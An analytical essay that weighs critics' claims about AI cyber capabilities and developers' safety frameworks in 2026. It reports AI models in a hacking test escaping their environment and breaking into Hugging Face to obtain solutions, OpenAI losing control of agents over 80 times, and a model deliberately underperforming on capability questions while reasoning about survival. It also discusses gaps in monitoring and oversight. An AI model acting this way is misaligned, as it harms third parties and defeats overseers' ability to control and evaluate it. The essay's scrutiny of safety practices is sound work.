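These networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Even so, Axios' "out of reach" claim needed qualifying less than four months after publication, because a model had carried out a complete attack by itself, though only on an easy target.

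### Were the sceptics of Mythos Preview right?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It did not release the model to the public, but gave companies access through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Marcus was worried at first and called again for regulation. But he soon wrote that "we were played" in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*.

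One of his reasons was that Mythos Preview was only "incrementally better" than recent models. The writer Cal Newport made a similar case in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, where he called the model's 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, "solid incremental progress". But percentage points are a poor measure of progress near the top of a scale, and Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6.

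AISI's results go against this claim on cyber ability, and so does Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of all the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The lead was in exploit development, or turning a known vulnerability into a working attack.

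Marcus also argued that models anyone can download could already, in simplified conditions, do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did. His claim holds up better for finding vulnerabilities than for exploiting them. The startup AISLE says even some small downloadable models recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models already were too.

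His remaining reason was that Anthropic had made the test easier by turning off sandboxing, which confines a program so that an attack on it can't spread. This objection is partly valid. AISI acknowledged that its networks were also easier than real ones. Mythos Preview did well on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on a browser component with standard protections switched on, but success there means running code inside the browser's sandbox, not escaping from it.

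Sceptics who said that GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos Preview were also partly right. Anthropic had expected its lead to last six to 18 months, according to *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026). That estimate was too confident, since GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in AISI's tests 23 days after the announcement. But Epoch AI explains that many early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners was clearly stronger.

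Marcus's May article, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes a narrower and mostly sound argument about METR's time-horizon graph for software tasks, not AISI's cyber tests. He objected that the graph counts a 50% success rate as success, and that METR's tasks would leave plenty of headroom if the bar were 80%. AISI does require 80%, and Mythos Preview still beat its longest cyber tasks. His objection therefore doesn't carry over to cyber, though this result doesn't refute it for METR's tasks. Unreliability is also a smaller handicap for attackers than for a company selling software, since an attacker who fails four times in ten can try again, at least where nobody is watching.

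Marcus's stronger points were that software skill is not general intelligence and that exponential growth does not continue forever. AISI likewise warned that its curve was not a prediction. Marcus also cited an analysis by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who placed Mythos Preview close to trend on Epoch AI's index of general ability. According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam's point was that Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the analysis was meaningful. Even if Naam is right about general ability, a model can be on trend overall and far above trend in hacking.

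Nobody yet knows how dangerous this cyber capability is in practice. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Against credulous AI hype* argues that people with better tools for finding vulnerabilities should be better at keeping new models under control, and accuses commentators of replacing analysis with hype. Defenders are finding more vulnerabilities. Across 21 organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more serious ones in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may reflect how much companies spent on looking.

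## Did OpenAI's models reach the Critical cyber level before OpenAI said so?

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July and called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". Several outsiders thought the incident showed that OpenAI should classify a model as Critical, which it had never done. It did so on 1 September, but the model was Astra, which OpenAI says had no part in the incident.

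Critics claim that OpenAI had a model at the Critical level by July and, more specifically, that the models that broke into Hugging Face were at that level. Astra's ruling is mostly relevant to the first claim.

### What makes a model Critical

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. OpenAI gives them no names, but these will do:

- The *zero-day condition*: the model can, with no human help, find zero-days and build working exploits for them. These must be "of all severity levels" and must cover many critical systems that are hardened and in real use. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, so they have no fix for it.
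- The *whole-attack condition*: when somebody gives it only a high-level goal, the model can invent a new strategy for a cyberattack and carry out the whole attack against "hardened targets".

The whole-attack condition resembles part of the High threshold, which covers models that automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Unlike a High model, a Critical model must come up with something new, against a tougher target, with very little instruction. How new the approach and how tough the target must be are matters of judgment.

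A Critical rating has much heavier consequences than a High one. OpenAI says a Critical model needs safeguards even during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". It also commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified them. If that was still true in July 2026, a Critical rating would have required OpenAI to stop developing the model until it had done so. This gave OpenAI a reason to avoid the rating, but it is not evidence that OpenAI did.

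### What three critics told Fortune

On 25 July, four days after the disclosure, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported the views of three people from advocacy and policy groups.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, said it "looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria". He asked whether OpenAI disputed that and whether it would have Critical-standard safeguards in place before going further.

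Tyler Johnston (spelled "Johnson" in Fortune), founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" of the threshold would put the models above it, because they had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and used several zero-days. But he thought OpenAI could disagree, since the zero-day condition covers exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones used in July were severe enough. Perhaps a model would first have to show that it could take deep control of a computer's operating system.

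Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not cross the line into Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

So Calvin and Johnston made crossing claims, with hedges, while Wildeford's remark is closer to an evidence challenge. None of them was forecasting. The incident was public and so was the framework, and they compared the two. That takes less foresight than saying in January that a model would be Critical by the summer. (Johnston also connected the incident to a complaint he had made in February, which had turned on whether an earlier model had long-range autonomy.)

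OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the matter and would publish a technical report. On 28 July OpenAI added that after the review it would go over the matter with its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI normally decides whether a model has reached a threshold this way, so it was reasonable to expect a decision.

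### Do the July facts fit the definition?

The critics have a stronger case on the whole-attack condition. Nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face. The models were taking a test of hacking ability and broke in to get the solutions. The test did instruct them to pursue "advanced exploitation", but they chose the target and planned the attack themselves. This seems to more than satisfy the requirement of a high-level goal.

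OpenAI's own account supports the claim of novelty. The company said the incident showed that advanced models can find and use "novel attack paths" in real systems, even when they can't see the source code. I don't think the framework's wording is precise enough to separate a new attack path from a new strategy, even though a model might create a new path by combining well-known techniques in an order nobody had tried against that target. If OpenAI relies on that distinction, it would need to explain it.

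Whether the targets were "hardened" is harder to settle. OpenAI described its own test environment as "highly isolated", and Hugging Face had a security team that detected and stopped the activity, whereas AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the incident exposed vulnerabilities in the company's training and testing set-up, so the environment was weaker than OpenAI had thought. It would be circular to conclude from the break-in alone that the targets weren't hardened. A fair judgment would require knowing how well a skilled human team would have done against the same systems, and nobody has published that.

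The zero-day condition fits the facts less well. The models did find and use previously unknown flaws without help, but the condition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the incident involved only a few systems. A site for sharing AI models is also an odd example of a critical system if the term means something like a power grid or a hospital network. Johnston's caveat about severity further weakens the fit. The models may still have had the ability, but one incident can't demonstrate it.

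OpenAI's framework rates models with roughly the reduced refusals used in the test, which weakens the objection that the test conditions were unrepresentative. One successful attack may not show reliability, but in February OpenAI had counted a single success in 16 attempts as a pass on its simulated networks, which weakens that objection to the critics too.

A better objection is that a threshold applies to one model at a time, and OpenAI said that a combination of its models drove the incident. These were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and an unreleased research prototype that it described as even more capable. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report in August named the prototype as the primary driver. So if either model was Critical, it was more likely the prototype.

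### OpenAI's rulings on Astra

On 7 August, thirteen days after the Fortune article, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of testing. In the same post, it said it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

On 1 September, 25 days later, the company went further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that "we now believe Astra meets" the Critical threshold. This is a stronger statement than OpenAI's first High rulings in biology and cybersecurity, both of which were precautionary. It gave three main pieces of evidence:

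- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known vulnerabilities.
- OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, a browser component. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text, and it used two zero-days along the way.
- In assessments led by human experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, and another that turned an ordinary user account into one with full control of the machine.

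The operating-system result is close to the demonstration Johnston had said might be necessary. He had correctly identified what the public evidence about the July models lacked.

The public case that Astra meets the Critical threshold still has gaps. OpenAI describes one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, which is few for a condition that requires "many" systems. The condition also excludes human intervention, but experts led the most impressive tests, and the post does not explain how much they helped. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold is also looser than the definition. It describes a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", which omits the definition's phrase about all severity levels and seems to allow a person to guide some of the steps.

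This looseness helps the critics. If OpenAI judged Astra by the looser definition in its summary, it should judge the July prototype the same way, and the prototype would then come closer to Critical than it does under the strict wording.

### What Irregular found when it tested Astra

The best outside evidence comes from Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its main test, FrontierCyber, gives a model real, current software and hardware and a goal to achieve, with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these results:

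| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None | None |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra was a big step up from GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded at least once on nine of ten multi-stage scenarios, the kind of test that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed completely in February. It also found zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system.

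But Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That does not fit easily with the ruling, because both conditions in the definition it was based on mention hardened targets. The content sandbox was off in Irregular's browser challenge, so the attack Astra built there would not have been enough by itself against an ordinary browser. OpenAI's experts, however, reported a complete attack.

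Both reports can be accurate. Irregular's "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than the framework's "hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have spent more effort on a few targets than Irregular could spend on each of its 226 targets. In 2025, OpenAI also got much better performance from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than Irregular did. Irregular sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard ones than on the Easy ones, so those labels are a rough guide at best. The lack of progress on evading detection matters more, because well-defended targets are monitored.

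On this evidence, Astra probably meets the zero-day condition if "many" is read generously, and one condition is enough to reach the Critical level. It has not been publicly shown to meet the whole-attack condition. OpenAI also had little to gain from ruling too early, since the ruling brought delays and restricted access, although a reputation for powerful models has some commercial value.

### Did OpenAI ever rate the July prototype?

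OpenAI said on 28 July that it would review the matter under the framework, but it does not appear to have published a ruling on the research prototype. The system card's section on internal deployment discusses the Hugging Face incident and the controls that followed, but does not assign the prototype a level. The card's change log lists six revisions between 9 and 29 September, none of which concerns the prototype or the cyber ruling.

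| Model | Part in the July incident | OpenAI's published cyber ruling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Took part | High |
| Research prototype | Primary driver | None found |
| Astra | None, according to OpenAI | Could not rule out Critical (7 August), Critical (1 September) |

OpenAI has hinted at its view. On 1 September it called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", which leaves open whether an undesignated model had reached it earlier. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level", which, read literally, means the prototype had not reached it. But that sentence comes from a product launch and gives no reasoning about the prototype, so it is weak evidence about the most disputed model of the year.

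A statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, points the other way. In August he explained that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the prototype because the company had underestimated the prototype's abilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's beliefs about the prototype before July are therefore poor evidence of its real ability. The prototype was not necessarily Critical, though, since a company can underestimate a High model too.

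Outsiders can't test the prototype because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted researchers' access. Those steps were sensible, and they also made the framework's requirement to halt development largely moot for that model. OpenAI could still settle most of the argument by running the prototype, under strict isolation, on the 20 recent browser flaws it used to test Astra, and publishing the score.

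### Were the critics right?

The critics' general claim that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level held up. OpenAI confirmed it 38 days after the Fortune article, under the same wording the critics had used, and its ruling was not just a precaution. The claim was probably true when the critics made it. Axios reports that an internal model from the same family as Astra also took unauthorised actions in a separate test run on the day of the incident. Astra's family therefore existed by mid-July, although an early version may have been weaker than the one OpenAI tested in August.

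The critics deserve modest credit. They based their claim on the prototype, but the ruling that confirmed the general claim was about another model and used evidence they had never seen. They were closer to the truth than OpenAI's public position in July, which was that its strongest assessed models were High. That was partly luck, because a more capable model was weeks away from assessment.

The public evidence isn't enough to settle whether OpenAI's models reached the Critical level before OpenAI said so. The critics have a reasonable case that the prototype met the whole-attack condition, though that case depends on whether the systems it attacked count as hardened. Their case that it met the zero-day condition is weak. The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol leans against them, because OpenAI rated it High, it was not the main driver of the incident, and it solved well under half as many of Irregular's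 real-world challenges as Astra did.

Wildeford's challenge held up best. He asked OpenAI to explain how the threshold worked if the July incident did not cross it, and the company has not publicly done so. Calvin's question about safeguards was partly answered. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident, kept larger runs on hold for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August, four days before it ruled Astra Critical. OpenAI had already written the safeguards needed to lift a halt by the time the ruling could trigger one.

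### Rewriting the framework

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Most of the document dated from 2023. The Next Web reported that outside organisations would help with the revision, and that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which had been responsible for the framework.

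The most concrete change came before any new text, when OpenAI began to require monitoring that samples every token a model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power and applies to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This requirement would have covered the prototype if OpenAI had judged the prototype's ability correctly.

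The old definitions were still in use on 27 October, 56 days after the Astra ruling, when OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra and said that it too met the Critical cyber threshold. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) cites the April 2025 version of the framework for the definition. GPT-6.1 Terra costs half as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, and OpenAI gives copying details from invoices into accounting software as an example of its use. The model kept the protections built for Astra. The test results that Help Net Security reports cover office work, coding and science, so outsiders can't use them to check the cyber ruling.

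OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework by the start of December, but it did propose standards for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a plan by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, under which companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed capability limit. The plan leaves open who would enforce this. For the first limit, companies would have to prove that people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI says gets harder as models become more capable. OpenAI had already reported in the Astra system card that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

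OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token that comes next in the text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

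One advantage of such a measure in a case like July's is that OpenAI could compute it for any model in training, including a prototype it never planned to release, without first suspecting that the model was dangerous. But Pachocki concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and leave out the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains probably matter a great deal for long attacks. The figures OpenAI has published also come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

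## Were outsiders right about autonomy and AI research thresholds?

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked for about two and a half days with nobody directing them. Five months earlier, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex that OpenAI's own rules required against models acting on their own.

Within days of the model's release on 5 February, the Midas Project argued that the model's High rating required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from making misleading statements about whether they comply. The group therefore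 claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by breaking its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

### What the framework required

The dispute comes down to a few lines that OpenAI wrote in April 2025:

- In the table of thresholds, one of the measures listed for a model at High in cybersecurity is "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment". That entry does not mention autonomy.
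- The neighbouring column explains why such a model is dangerous. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get around sandboxing or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".
- A separate table defines long-range autonomy as the ability to "execute a long-horizon sequence of actions sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model", such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. The response listed there is a safeguards report on misalignment if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area.

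OpenAI read the words "in conjunction with" as limiting when the safeguards were required, as well as describing the danger. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. It acknowledged that readers could think any internal deployment of a model at High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards, however little autonomy the model had. It promised to make the narrower meaning explicit in a later version. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who later argued that the July models had reached Critical, said of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

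The framework's text fairly clearly fits the critics' reading better than OpenAI's, though OpenAI's is not absurd. If a risk arises only when a model has autonomy, it makes sense to require the safeguard only then. But the framework lists claims that OpenAI might make to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, and the first, which neither side seems to have stressed, is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". So a lack of autonomy was one of the ways to *meet* the requirement. If OpenAI thought GPT-5.3-Codex could not act by itself for long, the natural course was to write a safeguards report arguing this and have the Safety Advisory Group assess it.

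On that view the breach was partly procedural, since OpenAI told Nolan that the advisory group had confirmed the judgment about autonomy. But the procedure matters, because a safeguards report has to cover how well the safeguards work and what risk remains, which takes more than a sentence in a system card.

If the critics are right that a High rating in any tracked area is enough to require a misalignment report, OpenAI also owed one for every model it treated as High in biology, starting with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Its breaches would then have begun more than six months before the one the Midas Project complained about. But the rule appears in a column headed "Potential response", which sounds more like an intention than a commitment. The critics' case is much stronger if it relies only on the cybersecurity entry, which has no such hedge.

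### Did GPT-5.3-Codex lack long-range autonomy?

OpenAI's defence also depended on its claim that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", which a spokesperson told Nolan was based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had not settled what level of it would count. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the ability, and pointed out that the company's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

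The system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's attacks on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that had early access, found that the model was still making meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis and 50 million or more tokens. However, the model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios and failed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network.

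Judging by the outside evidence, OpenAI was probably right that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The framework's definition requires a sequence of actions long enough and good enough to carry out something like a serious cyberattack. A model that can search for a flaw for thirty hours but can't connect the steps of an attack doesn't meet it.

OpenAI's reasoning was weaker than its conclusion, because it applied opposite standards of proof to two closely related abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because the model had not demonstrated it. Yet OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model could automate whole cyber operations at the High level. A model with that ability could surely carry out a sequence of actions long enough for a cyberattack, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could be unsure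 about the first ability and confident that the model lacked the second. OpenAI could reply that a human may still choose the direction of an automated operation, or that long-range autonomy sometimes includes tricking people as well as computers. Those distinctions might hold, but they are too fine for proxy tests to measure.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, gave another reason for caution. It instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to compromise another model during training, for instance by planting hidden behaviour in it, and scored the attempts. The model's best of ten attempts averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and it beat human machine-learning practitioners. OpenAI's argument about autonomy depended mainly on what the model was unable to do, and Apollo noted that gains like these may reduce confidence in such arguments.

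The tasks were short, though, and Apollo told the model to commit the sabotage. When Apollo tested the model without such an instruction, it found low rates of covert deception. It also found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities, in some cases while reasoning about "optimizing for survival".

By the time of the release, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed a model's actions afterwards and could not stop them. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. So if the critics' reading was correct, OpenAI could not have satisfied the requirement with its monitoring and would have had to rely on the claim that the model lacked autonomy.

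The Midas Project's challenge to OpenAI's evidence therefore held up, because OpenAI had no good test for the ability its defence depended on. The claim that OpenAI breached its framework is probably right. No court or regulator has decided whether OpenAI broke SB 53.

### What the July incident does and does not show

Johnston returned to the argument after the Hugging Face break-in, telling Nolan in July that the model behind it "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asking where the safeguards were. He was right about the autonomy, because models that choose a target, work on it over a weekend and break in are carrying out a long sequence of actions sufficient for a cyberattack, whether or not they crossed the Critical threshold.

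Both July models were considerably more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, the model he had complained about in February. On Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex never succeeded. Because this ability improved so much in those five months, the incident is almost no evidence that the February model had it.

The incident also weakens OpenAI's position. Even if long-range autonomy was always a condition, at least one model treated as High in cybersecurity now seemed to meet it, so the misalignment safeguards were required under OpenAI's own reading. OpenAI could argue that the requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment" and that it was running a test. But about 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack, and a test with that many agents needs much the same supervision as ordinary internal use.

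In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete but did not consider its own figures robust, so it could not have determined beforehand how autonomous the model was.

The part of the February complaint that has held up best is its underlying practical worry, that OpenAI was not ready to catch a capable model misbehaving inside the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which concerns the incident, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment. That allegation is unproven. The complaint also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Such a delay is what one would expect of a company without monitoring fast enough to interrupt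 an attack, a weakness OpenAI had itself described in February. OpenAI began to require faster monitoring in August.

The critics pointed out a missing protection about five months before its absence mattered, but they did not forecast a break-in.

### How California responded

In February the California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state acted publicly only after the July incident. It announced a formal investigation in September, and around the end of that month it subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued the company on 16 November.

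The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). This sounds like the Midas Project's complaint, but the lawsuit's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

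IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they probably vary a lot in seriousness. They are not 80 confirmed attacks on other organisations, but they make it harder to treat July as a freak event. OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that all the major labs have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

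No court has ruled on any of this. A win for California would support the critics' general view of OpenAI's testing, but it might not settle whether the company broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but its public position had changed by August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen the law (Fortune, 2026). One expert Fortune consulted thought a tougher law might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

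### The second complaint under SB 53

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The new complaint was about a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May and uses to meet legal requirements. In it, OpenAI committed to assess each new model in four areas (cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each.

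Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no such tiers. The Midas Project also noted that the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did use to assess these models, includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and that the newer document "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements".

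This complaint is much easier to check than the February one, which required deciding what "in conjunction with" means and measuring an ability that has no good test. Here, readers only need to check whether the system cards include the tiers. The cards omit them, as the complaint says, and OpenAI's reply does not address the omission. The legal claim is still open because OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, and a court might find that sufficient.

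The two complaints are slightly in tension. Forlini describes the May document as the policy that SB 53 requires. If so, it is unclear what bound OpenAI in February, before that document existed. In Nolan's account, OpenAI disputed the Midas Project's reading of the Preparedness Framework, but not that the law obliged the company to follow it. If the case ever reaches court, whether the law did so in February may be the first thing the lawyers argue about.

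### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's 2023 framework would have covered long-range autonomy under model autonomy. In April 2025 the company split that category into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked area with High and Critical thresholds. Long-range autonomy became a research topic with no thresholds, as did autonomous replication and adaptation (a model surviving, copying itself and gathering resources without help). The AI 2025 respondents were right that OpenAI would report Medium autonomy, but OpenAI soon dropped the scale they were forecasting on. Since then, self-improvement has been the only part of the old category in which OpenAI could announce a crossing.

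A model reaches High when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. Possible signs of this, according to OpenAI, are either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, with that pace continuing for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

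In self-improvement, Critical requires OpenAI to halt development, as it does in cybersecurity, while High requires only security controls. OpenAI already needs the same controls for any model it rates High in biology, so also rating such a model High in self-improvement would add almost nothing to its obligations. OpenAI therefore has little practical reason to hide a High crossing, though it may want to avoid or announce one for publicity.

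OpenAI ruled GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in November 2025 and did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In the later case it said that it could "rule out" High, a much firmer statement than it made about cybersecurity in the same document. It relied on two tests:

- Monorepo-Bench gives the model a description of a change to OpenAI's own code and checks the result with hidden tests. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as the GPT-5.2 models.
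- OpenAI-Proof Q&A asks the model to diagnose 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex.

Flat results on both tests are some evidence that the model had not crossed a threshold its predecessor was below. They are weaker evidence about the threshold itself, which concerns how much more researchers get done with the model's help, because neither test measures that. OpenAI's summary in the system card also shortens the definition to a model "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer", which describes skill rather than impact. An agent that is worse than a mid-career engineer might have the same impact if every researcher can run fifty copies overnight, and a brilliant one might have little impact if a shortage of computing power holds up all the experiments.

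This began to matter in September 2026, when OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern sounds junior to a mid-career engineer, and a system that needs well-defined tasks certainly can't do all of an engineer's job. But a tool that does several days of skilled work on request and is available to everyone at the company could easily help its researchers as much as giving each of them a good assistant.

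As of early October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any model was High in self-improvement. Outsiders who claim it has already crossed this threshold have a reasonable case, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question. OpenAI's definition concerns how much more its researchers accomplish than they did in 2024, so it would help if the company published an estimate of that.

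### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's 2025 policy set its first AI research threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. The model only has to match a beginner, but it has to do the whole job, including the parts nobody writes down. Even so, Anthropic has found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models have crossed the threshold.

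In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which seems to point in the opposite direction.

The figures are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the original time, and the pace would rise by a factor of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work. The real effect could be larger, because researchers with easy access to help try things they would otherwise have skipped. It could also be smaller, because Claude does not work instantly and people still supervise the work it leads. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, which is another reason not to rely on the exact percentage.

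Even taken at face value, the 26% figure does not show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because leading a quarter of the work under supervision is different from doing all of one junior person's job. But the speed of the change matters for predictions. The measure rose from under 1% to 26% in about seven months, and it could pass 50% quite soon or stall if the remaining work is harder.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research in 2026 will provide a partial check on 31 December. Neither Anthropic's figures nor OpenAI's description of its research intern shows anything close to that level of automation, so it probably won't happen by then.

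## Did outsiders do better than the developers' own warnings, or than a simple rule?

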